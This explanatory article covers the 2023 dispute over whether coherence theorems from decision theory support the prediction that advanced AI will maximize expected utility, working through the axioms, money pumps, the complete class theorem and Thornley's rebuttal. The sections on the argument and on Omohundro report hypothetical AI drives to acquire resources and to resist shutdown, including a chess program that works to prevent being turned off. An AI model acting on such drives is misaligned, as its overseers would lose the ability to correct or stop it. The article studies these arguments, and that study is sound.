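# The 2023 dispute over whether coherence theorems support AI risk arguments

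## Expected utility, money pumps and the argument for AI risk

Coherence arguments hold that an agent whose choices are inconsistent will lose things it values, so a capable agent will come to choose consistently. Since 2007, writers on AI risk have used these arguments to predict that very capable AI systems would maximize expected utility. An agent that does this acts as though it scores every possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest weighted average.

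On 20 February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published an essay, "There are no coherence theorems", on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk. Thornley argued that the mathematical results usually cited for this prediction do not support it. Several prominent people in the field disagreed, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing Thornley had criticized in the essay.

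### Lotteries, axioms and representation

Decision theorists treat a choice under uncertainty as a choice between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A picnic with a 30% chance of rain is a lottery, and so is a sure thing, which has one outcome with probability 1. An agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. If it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, it strictly prefers X. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent between them.

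In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that these preferences can be represented by numbers if they meet four conditions. Below, pX + (1−p)Z is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, with 0 < p < 1.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
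- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, whatever Z and p are.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

The theorem, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for a finite set of outcomes, is that for any agent who satisfies all four there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

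Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to the outcome ω. Each side of the inequality is an expected utility.

An agent's utilities can be derived from its preferences between gambles. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst. If p = 0.7, the outcome has utility 0.7. The independence axiom then allows the outcome to be replaced by its equivalent gamble in any larger lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so the utility function u is unique only up to a change of scale to au + b, with a > 0, like the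 change from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

An agent that meets the theorem's conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility, whether or not it calculates expected utilities internally. Expected utilities are real numbers, so for any two of them, either one is larger or they are equal. An agent therefore cannot be represented this way if, for some pair of lotteries, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

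### Indifference and preferential gaps

People have long doubted completeness. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Aumann thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real life, but that unlike them it was also hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

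The usual defence of completeness is that people do eventually choose. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions this argument but sides with the doubters. An agent offered X or Y often enough will always take X, always take Y, or sometimes take each. The first two patterns look like strict preference and the third looks like indifference, so there seems to be no pattern left that would show an incomplete preference.

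Thornley answers that an agent can lack a strict preference between two options in two different ways, and that slightly improving or worsening one option shows which applies. One is indifference, where any improvement to either option (a *sweetening*) or any worsening (a *souring*) creates a strict preference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold $10. Adding a dollar to the first pot makes the agent strictly prefer it, while removing a dollar instead makes the agent strictly prefer the second.

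Now suppose the choice is between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and again the agent has no strict preference. If a dollar were added to the egg, many people would still have no preference between the two options, although they prefer the egg and a dollar to the egg alone. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that persists through some small sweetening (improvement) or souring (worsening) of an option. Adding a large enough sum may still create a preference, since a gap doesn't have to persist through every such change.

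The test works because of transitivity. If an agent is indifferent between A and B, and strictly prefers a sweetened A+ to A, then by transitivity it must also prefer A+ to B. An agent with a gap between A and B can lack a preference between A+ and B too, and no utility function can represent its preferences. A utility function would have to treat the gap as a tie, so the egg and the album would have the same utility, and so would the album and the egg-plus-a-dollar. The egg and the egg-plus-a-dollar would then have equal utilities, which contradicts the agent's preference for the extra dollar.

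Gaps are easiest to imagine when options have several features and the agent has no fixed exchange rate between them. Lederman describes a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges, and would gladly take one more of each, but who neither prefers nor disprefers trading two oranges for four apples. In the simplest version of the model, adding a fifth apple to the offer would not create a preference, but letting the consumer keep the two oranges would. This consumer doesn't seem confused, which is partly why economists have spent decades developing theories of choice without Completeness. It is also why an argument that capable agents will have complete preferences needs more than the observation that everyone has to choose.

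Indifference is also hard to distinguish from incompleteness in practice, a problem that Leonard Savage, another founder of the theory, was already discussing in 1954. A single choice between the egg and the album can't show which of the two it is. An observer needs at least a second choice, with the dollar added, and some confidence that the agent's tastes have not changed in between.

### Money pumps

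The losses from breaking the axioms might push an agent to obey them. A *dominated strategy* is a course of action that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leads an agent into a dominated strategy, so that it ends up worse off by its own standards.

In the classic case, an agent's preferences form a cycle. It strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a penny to swap any of these items for the one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers in turn.

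| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 cent |
| 2 | C | B | 2 cents |
| 3 | B | A | 3 cents |

The agent wanted to make each of these trades, but after the third it holds what it started with and is three cents poorer. It could have done better by keeping A and refusing every offer. If the trader repeats the cycle a hundred times, the agent loses three dollars. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a more vivid example, in which an academic with cyclic preferences over three job contracts pays a dean $60 to end up with the contract first offered, and the dean then prepares to offer the next one.

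Whether the pump works also depends on what the agent knows. Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a *decision tree*, with a node for each choice the agent faces and a branch for each option. An agent that knows the whole tree can reason by *backward induction*. It works out what it would do at the last node, takes that as settled, and then does the same for the node before.

To apply this to the cycle, suppose the trader leaves for good at the first refusal. At the last node, the agent would swap B for A. Accepting B at the second node therefore means ending up with A and three cents gone, while refusing means keeping C with one cent gone. The agent prefers C to A, so it refuses. At the first node, it chooses to pay a penny for C rather than keep A. The pump fails because the agent pays only one cent, for something it preferred to what it had. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty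 calls the general point the foresight response (an agent may see the exploitation coming and decline to trade) and offers a modified pump meant to avoid it. A money pump therefore always depends on assumptions about what the agent can foresee and how it plans, and these have to be defended separately from the mathematics.

### The argument in three steps

With these pieces in place, the argument that Thornley set out to rebut is short.

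1. There are coherence theorems, in Thornley's sense of the term: theorems by which any agent that is not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, but the argument for AI risk uses them to predict how future AI systems will behave. The prediction is appealing because it requires so little information about those systems. Engineers might build an advanced system in many different ways, but if all of them tend to remove self-defeating behaviour, the result is the same. The second step of the argument relies on the incentives to remove it. A system that wastes resources is a worse product and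 a weaker competitor, and if it can modify itself, it has a reason to stop wasting them. Levine, introducing the field to mathematicians in September 2026, still gives selection against exploitable preferences as one reason to expect agents to behave like utility maximizers.

The argument for AI risk needs a further inference, from maximizing expected utility to dangerous behavior. An agent can expect to achieve almost any goal better if it has more resources, and worse if someone switches it off or changes its goal. A maximizer therefore has a reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown, even though its designers asked for neither.

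### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

The argument appears to begin with Steve Omohundro, whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was one of several groups trying to build an AI that could improve itself. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement would make such systems converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economics. He explained his reasoning in plain words at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that September (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007).

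Earlier theorists had begun with axioms that a rational person ought to accept. Omohundro saw that this approach couldn't predict a machine's behavior, since a system that had evolved in some complicated way might obey any axioms or none. He said it would be a much stronger argument to show that breaking the axioms has bad consequences for the system. He therefore recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", which waste a system's resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view. His example was an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so spends its time and energy driving in circles. Other vulnerabilities concerned bets, both those with objective odds, as in roulette, and those where each bettor has to judge the odds, as at a horse race.

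Omohundro also argued that machines should be more coherent than animals. As a young man he had watched a bird attack its own reflection in a car bumper for hours at a time, every day for a month. Evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations that arise, and the bird's ancestors had never encountered car bumpers. A self-improving system would search for its weak points before anyone exploited them. Omohundro told the audience that if it removed them all, then by his theorem it must behave as a rational economic agent.

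From there Omohundro derived four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition of resources, and creativity. A chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins will win none after someone turns it off, so it ranks being turned off at the bottom and works to prevent it. Given a long enough horizon, it will also try to acquire a spaceship, because most matter and energy is in space. Omohundro allowed that a designer could write goals that conflict with the drives, but he claimed that an agent will follow them unless it is explicitly rewarded for doing otherwise.

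The derivation was in an eight-page appendix. Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, summarized it and made its second half clearer than the talk did. Suppose an agent values a coin flip between A and B at more than the probability-weighted average of its values for A and B. A bookmaker can sell the agent the coin flip, buy back whichever prize comes up at the agent's own valuation, and make a profit on average. Smith was impressed that Omohundro's version "hardly depends on any axioms at all", only on the wish to avoid exploitation. But the bookmaker's scheme assumes that the agent has a single definite price for A, for B and for the coin flip, and an agent with preferential gaps may have no such prices. Thornley later counted the neglect of Completeness as the first of two errors in the proof.

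### Yudkowsky's family of theorems

Much of the later discussion stems from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a website of mathematical and technical explanations. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) opens with somebody who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny and ends up with the mushroom slice he started with. The essay then builds up to a full account of utilities and probabilities.

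In one step of the argument, Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator named Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would cost $1 million and save one life, a dialysis machine $100,000 and save three, and hygiene training for nurses $10,000 and save an expected hundred. If Robert pays for the transplant but not the training, he could have saved more people by moving the money. Leaving aside options too large for his budget, he can avoid every such mistake only by choosing as if he had put one consistent price on a life. Yudkowsky stresses that Robert need not have a figure in mind and may find the idea of such a price repugnant.

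The step that brings in probability uses an experiment called the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, the first preference means that u($1m) is greater than 0.9 × u($5m). The second means that 0.45 × u($5m) is greater than 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives the opposite of the first inequality. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin flip added before each option, so the two preferences together violate Independence.

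Yudkowsky shows how the breach can lose the subject money. If a coin lands tails, the subject gets the million if a switch is set to A, or the 90% gamble if it is set to B. Before the flip, the subject pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. The coin lands tails, so the choice is now between a certain million and a gamble, and the subject pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

Yudkowsky wrote that all of this was one corner of a large family of coherence theorems that point to the same structure, and that being impossible to view as an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". That claim is nearly the first step of the argument for AI risk. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* is more tentative, saying that the taxi rides of an agent with circular preferences suggest that "we might be able to prove some kind of theorem" linking incoherence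 to dominated strategies. In a footnote to the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky conceded that its demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and that a mathematician would not call any of them a proof. For an actual theorem, Yudkowsky pointed to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but admitted to not knowing how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

The pizza example shows how easy it is to assume Completeness without noticing. Yudkowsky remarks that there are at least six consistent orderings of three toppings, and a footnote adds that there are more if one allows exact indifference. The total is then thirteen. But transitivity alone allows twenty-nine preference relations over three toppings, and the other sixteen leave at least one pair unranked. None of the sixteen contains a cycle, so the penny trick doesn't work on them.

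The essay claimed that a sufficiently powerful AI system would make no blunders that humans could spot, and so would look coherent to them. Yudkowsky did not expect any real system to be perfectly coherent, because that usually takes too much computation.

### Grace's pressure toward goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the argument on different grounds in 2018. He argued that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so calling a system a maximizer doesn't help predict what it will do. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, tried to defend a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021).

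Grace granted that even a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximizes some function, namely one that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. But a forecast depends on which behaviour is probable, and coherence could shift the probabilities a good deal without ruling anything out. She also argued that a system can look coherent from outside while its preferences conflict within. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy its owner a gym membership at $5 a week, agrees to an upgrade with morning classes at $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a membership no better than the first. One can always explain this sequence by inventing a preference, such as a preference for accepting salesmen's offers. But if the program in fact wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, it is failing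 by its own standards and has a reason to change.

The change might come from the system itself, from its designers, or from competition with systems that waste less. Grace expected the changed system to want roughly what it had wanted before, but to pursue it more forcefully because it had less internal conflict. That makes coherence a pressure toward goal-directed behaviour, and "at least weakly toward risk". She did not claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have been under it for some hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently in the Allais gambles. The pressure also acts only on things that already have preferences, a limit that AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes too.

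This position is more defensible than Omohundro's or Yudkowsky's, and it may well be right about the gym, but it still relies on the first step of the argument. In a footnote, Grace wrote that it was not clear to her that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights, and that she was assuming so because people commonly take the coherence arguments to show it. One of her examples depends on that assumption. She imagines a creature that is "indifferent" to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, and expects it to settle on a fixed rate of about twelve. If the creature cares about blue balls at all, this cannot be indifference, because raising the price by five blue balls does not change its attitude. It is a preferential gap, and Thornley would argue that a creature can keep one without ever losing out because of it.

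## What the cited theorems say

The first step of the argument for AI risk is a mathematical claim, which anyone can check by looking up the theorems. As Thornley explained in a reply to one critic, the claim is only that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation, which may never arise. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examines six results that writers on AI risk had cited and concludes that none of them supports even this fairly weak claim.

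A coherence theorem of the disputed kind would have to show, without assuming the axioms of expected utility, that an agent that avoids dominated strategies has both a utility function and a probability function. None of the six cited results shows this.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion | Mentions dominated strategies? | Constrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity | The agent is representable as maximizing expected utility | No | Preferences |
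| Savage | Preferences over acts satisfy seven postulates, including Completeness | The same, with probabilities derived from the preferences | No | Preferences and beliefs |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions satisfy a set of axioms, including Completeness | The same, with probabilities less tightly fixed | No | Preferences and beliefs |
| Dutch book | The agent's prices for bets match its degrees of belief | The agent is open to a sure loss exactly when its beliefs break the rules of probability | Yes | Beliefs |
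| Cox | Degrees of belief are numbers that respect logic | The numbers can be rescaled into probabilities | No | Beliefs |
| Complete class | Every outcome has a numerical utility | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some prior | Yes | Policies, given the utilities |

### Theorems that assume complete preferences

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that a utility function fits an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms. No utility function therefore fits an agent that violates one of them. The theorem does not involve trades, losses or exploitation, so it does not establish whether such an agent loses anything.

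Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) credits the "expected utility theorem" of von Neumann and his successors with showing that any agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility or else be vulnerable to exploitation. Omohundro added the part about exploitation and left out the axioms that the theorem assumes.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, the options come with known probabilities, as bets on a roulette wheel do but bets on an election don't. Leonard Savage removed this limitation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent chooses between *acts*, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, keeps the agent dry if it rains and burdens it needlessly if it doesn't. If the agent would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows, Savage infers that the agent considers rain more probable.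 From enough preferences of this kind, he recovers a full probability function and a utility function. But the first of his seven postulates is that the agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.

Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what it will do. Its characteristic axiom concerns averaging. If an employee would rather get a raise than be fired, then the news "I will be either promoted with a raise or fired" must rank somewhere between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

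EU(A) = Σ P_A(o)U(o),

where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o given A. Jeffrey reads this as an ordinary conditional probability, so the act counts as evidence about what will happen. The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem gives conditions under which an agent's ranking fits a formula of this kind, though the same ranking can often fit several different probability functions. Completeness is again one of the conditions.

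So all three theorems assume completeness, the property that Thornley doubts. They show what follows if a system has complete preferences, but they give no reason to expect that a system will have them.

### Theorems about belief

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a man is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells him both collects $1.20 and pays out $1. According to the Dutch book theorem, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit against an agent in this way exactly when the agent's degrees of belief violate the rules of probability. By a related result, an agent is also open to a sure loss if it plans to change its beliefs in response to evidence in any way other than the standard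 Bayesian one.

This is a result about dominated strategies, but it needs an assumption about what the agent will pay. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls the assumption Ramsey's Thesis and considers the objection that an agent should instead pay whatever price maximizes its expected utility. The two prices can differ, as they do for the man in the example. He assigns 0.6 to gaining 40 cents and 0.6 to losing 60 cents, so by this calculation a ticket at 60 cents is a bad deal. He would pay at most 50 cents, and two tickets at that price cost exactly the dollar they return. His beliefs are still incoherent, but these bets no longer lose him money. Pettigrew offers two replies on behalf of the Dutch book argument.

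Even if the Dutch book argument succeeds, it concerns beliefs, so someone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability can still have a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. Thornley's claim that Dutch book arguments place no constraints whatsoever on preferences is slightly too strong, since buying a ticket is itself a choice between some money and a gamble. But all the prizes are sums of money, which the agent can easily rank, so the argument doesn't cover the cases where a gap is likely.

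Cox's theorem, published by the physicist Richard Cox in 1946, is about an agent that gives each proposition a number to show how plausible it is. The plausibility of "not A" must depend only on that of A, and the plausibility of "A and B" must depend only on that of A and that of B given A. Logically equivalent propositions must get the same number. With some technical conditions added, the numbers can be rescaled into probabilities. Arbital gives the example of an agent that stores its beliefs as odds, so that odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.75. The theorem doesn't involve bets, and an agent could satisfy all its conditions without preferring anything to anything else.

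The AI safety researcher Abram Demski had already tried to fill the gap between these results by deriving all the usual axioms from generalized Dutch books. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski reported never having seen this done in full, and obtained a version of Jeffrey's theory in which utilities and probabilities may be nonstandard numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) calls the argument successful but unsatisfying, because Dutch books define belief as willingness to bet and money pumps define preference as willingness to pay. The second definition also makes Completeness hard to question, since an agent with one definite price for everything has already ranked everything by price.

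### Omohundro's two errors

In his 2007 appendix, by contrast, Omohundro did try to prove the theorem that the argument for AI risk requires. He set out to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Thornley finds two errors in the derivation, each involving an axiom that Omohundro left out.

One problem is the neglect of Completeness. Omohundro's example of driving in circles between three cities shows at most that an agent should have no cycle of strict preferences, but Transitivity requires more. An agent that strictly prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates Transitivity without having a cycle, so nobody can lead it in circles. Smith's summary of the appendix obscures this difference with the phrase "transitive (acyclic)".

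According to Thornley, Omohundro also took every transitive relation to be a total order, meaning one that ranks every pair. Being an ancestor of somebody is a transitive relation, but it doesn't rank two sisters. If the list of options is finite and the preferences contain no cycles, it is always possible to assign numbers so that a strictly preferred option gets the higher one. But the numbers also rank pairs that the agent leaves unranked. Giving the egg 1, the album 2 and the egg plus a dollar 3 correctly places the egg plus a dollar above the egg, but it also places the album above the egg, a pair the owner doesn't rank.

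Smith noticed that the derivation also needs something like money, and agents willing to pay it to reach better states. Smith treated this as a background detail, but it may be how the derivation came to assume Completeness without anyone noticing, since the bookmaker's scheme relies on definite prices.

The other error is neglecting Continuity, which rules out infinite differences in importance. Imagine an agent that always takes the option with the lowest chance of its own destruction and considers money only to break ties. It prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to destruction. Continuity requires it to prefer some gamble between $2 and destruction to a certain $1, but it never will, because every such gamble carries some risk of destruction. No ordinary utility function fits this agent, since destruction would have to be infinitely worse than getting $1.

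Yet this agent has complete and transitive preferences, satisfies Independence, and doesn't pursue dominated strategies. It would give up a fortune for a tiny gain in safety, but that isn't a dominated choice, because safety is what it most wants. So it is a counterexample to the first step of the argument for AI risk even if no agent ever has a preferential gap. The counterexample is less troubling for people who expect advanced AI to resemble a utility maximizer, because the agent still behaves much like one. It assigns each outcome two numbers, and compares the averages of the second only when the averages of the first are equal.

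Omohundro described his argument about gambles with known odds as a simpler variant of one in a 1987 paper by the economist Jerry Green. Thornley found that Green assumes every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom except Independence, and claims only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for Independence.

### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky had cited the complete class theorem in 2017, and some of Thornley's critics considered it the best candidate for a coherence theorem. Unlike the representation theorems, it is about dominated strategies, and unlike the Dutch book theorem, it has a conclusion about maximizing expected utility.

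The theorem comes from statistics. In the textbook version in Rougier (2015), *Statistical Decision Theory*, a statistician doesn't know which of several states of the world is true. She makes an observation, whose probability depends on the state, and then chooses an action. A *decision rule* specifies which action she takes after each possible observation. Each action has a *loss* in each state, given by a real number, and the *risk* of a rule in a given state is its average loss in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it.

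Abraham Wald's theorem is that, when there are finitely many actions and states, a decision rule is admissible if and only if it minimizes expected loss for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. A prior is a set of probabilities held before the observation.

The theorem is easier to follow with gains instead of losses. Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. Rice is worth 10 to her in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, millet is the reverse, and beans are worth 4 either way. Potatoes, which she can't get at first, would be worth 6 either way.

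| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Expected utility if P(wet) = 0.2 | If P(wet) = 0.5 | If P(wet) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Millet | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Beans | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Potatoes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Neither rice nor millet alone dominates beans, since each does worse than beans in one kind of year. But the farmer could toss a coin and plant rice on heads and millet on tails. That policy has an expected utility of 5 in both wet and dry years, which is higher than that of beans in either.

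Let p be her probability of a wet year. Rice has an expected utility of 10p and millet 10(1−p). The larger of these is never below 5, so beans, at 4, are not the best choice under any prior. Potatoes do at least as well as rice when p is 0.6 or less, and at least as well as millet when p is 0.4 or more, so they are optimal for any p from 0.4 to 0.6. No mixture of rice and millet dominates potatoes. The two tests agree in both cases, as the theorem requires.

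Game theory has a closely related result, in which the uncertainty is about what other players will do. Battigalli (2025) writes in *Justifiability and Dominance* that versions of it already existed in statistics when David Pearce rediscovered it in a 1984 paper.

Bayesian updating becomes relevant when the farmer can observe something before planting. Suppose she has a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of year, and she plants rice when it predicts rain and millet when it predicts drought. This rule is worth 8 in both wet and dry years, so it dominates always planting potatoes. Rougier shows that the best rule for a given prior picks the best action after each observation, using the updated probabilities. If the farmer starts at p = 0.5, a forecast of rain raises her probability to 0.8, and rice is then worth 8 to her against 6 for potatoes. If she starts at p = 0.1, the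 same forecast raises it only to about 0.31, and she should still plant millet.

The theorem also covers a whole policy at once, so it is more demanding than it may appear. Suppose the farmer gets two choices between prizes on the same day.

- In the morning, she can have 20 if the year is wet or 10 if it is dry, and she takes the 10.
- In the afternoon, she can have 20 if the year is dry or 10 if it is wet, and again she takes the 10.

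The morning choice makes sense only if p is at most 1/3, and the afternoon choice only if p is at least 2/3, so no single prior supports both. Together, the two choices give her 10 whatever happens, while the two prizes she refused would have given her 20. So for an agent that does have a numerical utility for every outcome, avoiding dominated policies means acting on one consistent set of probabilities.

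Demski values the theorem because it doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent. In a Dutch book, someone takes the agent's money, whereas here an adviser can help the farmer by pointing out a policy that is better in every state. But finding that policy can be hard. Rougier warns that an admissible rule need not dominate a given inadmissible one. Rice is admissible and beans are not, but a farmer who switches from beans to rice does worse in a dry year. Statisticians still use inadmissible rules. Charles Stein showed that the standard maximum likelihood estimate is inadmissible for the common problem of estimating the mean of a multivariate normal distribution, when errors are measured by their squares. Rougier notes that maximum likelihood remains the most widely used method of its kind.

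### How the proof works

One half of the proof shows that if a policy maximizes expected utility for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, no other policy dominates it. A dominating policy would do at least as well in every state and better in at least one, so it would have a higher expected utility.

The other half represents each policy as a point on a graph, with its utility in a wet year on the horizontal axis and its utility in a dry year on the vertical axis. Rice is at (10,0), millet at (0,10) and potatoes at (6,6). Tossing a coin between two policies gives a point on the line between them, so with randomization the available points fill a triangle.

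If potatoes are undominated, no available point lies directly above them, directly to their right, or both above and to the right. The region of points that would improve on potatoes therefore doesn't overlap the triangle. Both regions are convex, meaning that each contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so by a standard theorem a straight line separates them. With more than two states, the line becomes a *hyperplane*, a flat surface of higher dimension.

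The slope of the separating line gives the prior. Policies with the same expected utility lie on a line of slope −p/(1−p). Any line through (6,6) with a slope between −2/3 and −3/2 keeps the whole triangle on one side. These two limiting slopes correspond to p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, the same limits as before. Because the menu is finite, the shape has flat sides, so there is always a separating line that gives every state a positive probability. With infinitely many states or actions, the results become much more technical, and Demski thinks the case for Bayesianism is weaker there.

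### Where the theorem assumes Completeness

Every step of the proof depends on plotting each policy with one real number for each state, so the agent must already have complete preferences over what it can get in each state.

An agent with a preferential gap can't meet this requirement. Suppose that in a wet year one policy yields the egg, another the egg and a dollar, and a third the album. The album then has no place on the horizontal axis, for the same reason that no utility function can represent the agent's preferences. Without that position, there is no triangle, separating line or prior. Thornley therefore concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences. Arbital's one-sentence version of the theorem openly assumes "a quantitative utility function on outcomes".

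The numbers must also do more than rank the outcomes. The coin toss between rice and millet is worth 5 only if the farmer values a known 50% chance of 10 at exactly half of 10. If the figures were thousands of dollars and she were afraid of ruin, she might well prefer a guaranteed $4,000 to the coin toss. So the theorem assumes the agent already maximizes expected utility when the odds are known, and extends this to cases where they are unknown.

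Demski tried to reduce these assumptions. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem can turn a plain ranking of outcomes within each state into numbers, but it requires all four axioms. Demski then sketched a way to do without two of them, Independence and Continuity. If the coin tosses are treated as part of the state of the world, any violation of Independence allows an improvement in every state, so admissibility rules it out. A theorem by Marcus Pivato makes Continuity unnecessary if infinite utilities are allowed. The sketch does not include a way to drop Completeness.

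One commenter on Thornley's essay argued that the theorem loses little by assuming complete preferences, because this is the weakest assumption from which anyone could hope to show that non-Bayesian policies are dominated. In the commenter's view, the theorem is meant for agents that want something and would like to know how to get it, so it doesn't have to prove that they want something. The commenter also held that wanting something coherently already requires complete preferences.

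Many agents seem able to compare any two outcomes. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible, and any two numbers of lives are comparable. The goal of Omohundro's chess program is measured in games won. When a goal is a single quantity, the complete class theorem yields results that include consistent probabilities and Bayesian updating, without assuming either.

Completeness is less plausible as a general account of wanting. Lederman's consumer clearly wants apples and oranges, but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If such wants are called incoherent, then "coherent" includes Completeness by definition, and the theorem can't also be the reason to expect capable agents to be coherent. Showing that the consumer loses something by leaving the exchange rate open would take a separate argument, usually a money pump.

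## Thornley's case that preferential gaps need not be exploitable

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson offers a money pump against agents with preferential gaps. His money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume complete preferences, so they depend on this one. In the second half of *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that an agent can keep its gaps without ever losing anything because of them.

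### The single-souring money pump

The simplest version, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, has two steps. Suppose a woman owns the Fabergé egg (A) and has a preferential gap between it and the wedding album (B). A trader offers her the album in exchange for the egg. If she refuses, the trader leaves. If she accepts, the trader offers to sell the egg back for the album and a dollar, which would leave her with the egg and a dollar less than she started with (A-).

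She strictly prefers A to A-, but she has a preferential gap between A and B, and another between B and A-, because a dollar is too little to create a preference. Swapping A for B doesn't go against her preferences, and neither does swapping B for A-. But if she makes both swaps, she ends up with the egg she started with and a dollar less, when she could have kept the egg without paying. If she flips a coin at each step, she has a one-half chance of keeping the egg, a one-quarter chance of ending up with the album, and a one-quarter chance of ending up with the egg but a dollar poorer.

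An owner who was indifferent between the egg and the album would strictly prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so she would refuse the second swap and avoid the loss.

A money pump is *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. This one is non-forcing, because the owner could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. Gustafsson points out that this makes it a poor way to exploit anyone. If the owner stops after the first swap, the trader has exchanged an album for an egg, which the trader may not have wanted to do.

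### Thornley's policy and its proof

Thornley proposes that agents with preferential gaps follow a policy of never choosing an option they consider strictly worse than one they have already turned down. Once the owner has given up the egg, she will not accept the egg less a dollar (A-), so she keeps the album. Her chance of ending up with A- falls from a quarter to zero. Keeping the album does not go against her preferences, since she had none between the album and A-.

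*There are no coherence theorems* includes a proof that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. It makes three assumptions.

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance what trades it will be offered.
- The agent can reason by backward induction.

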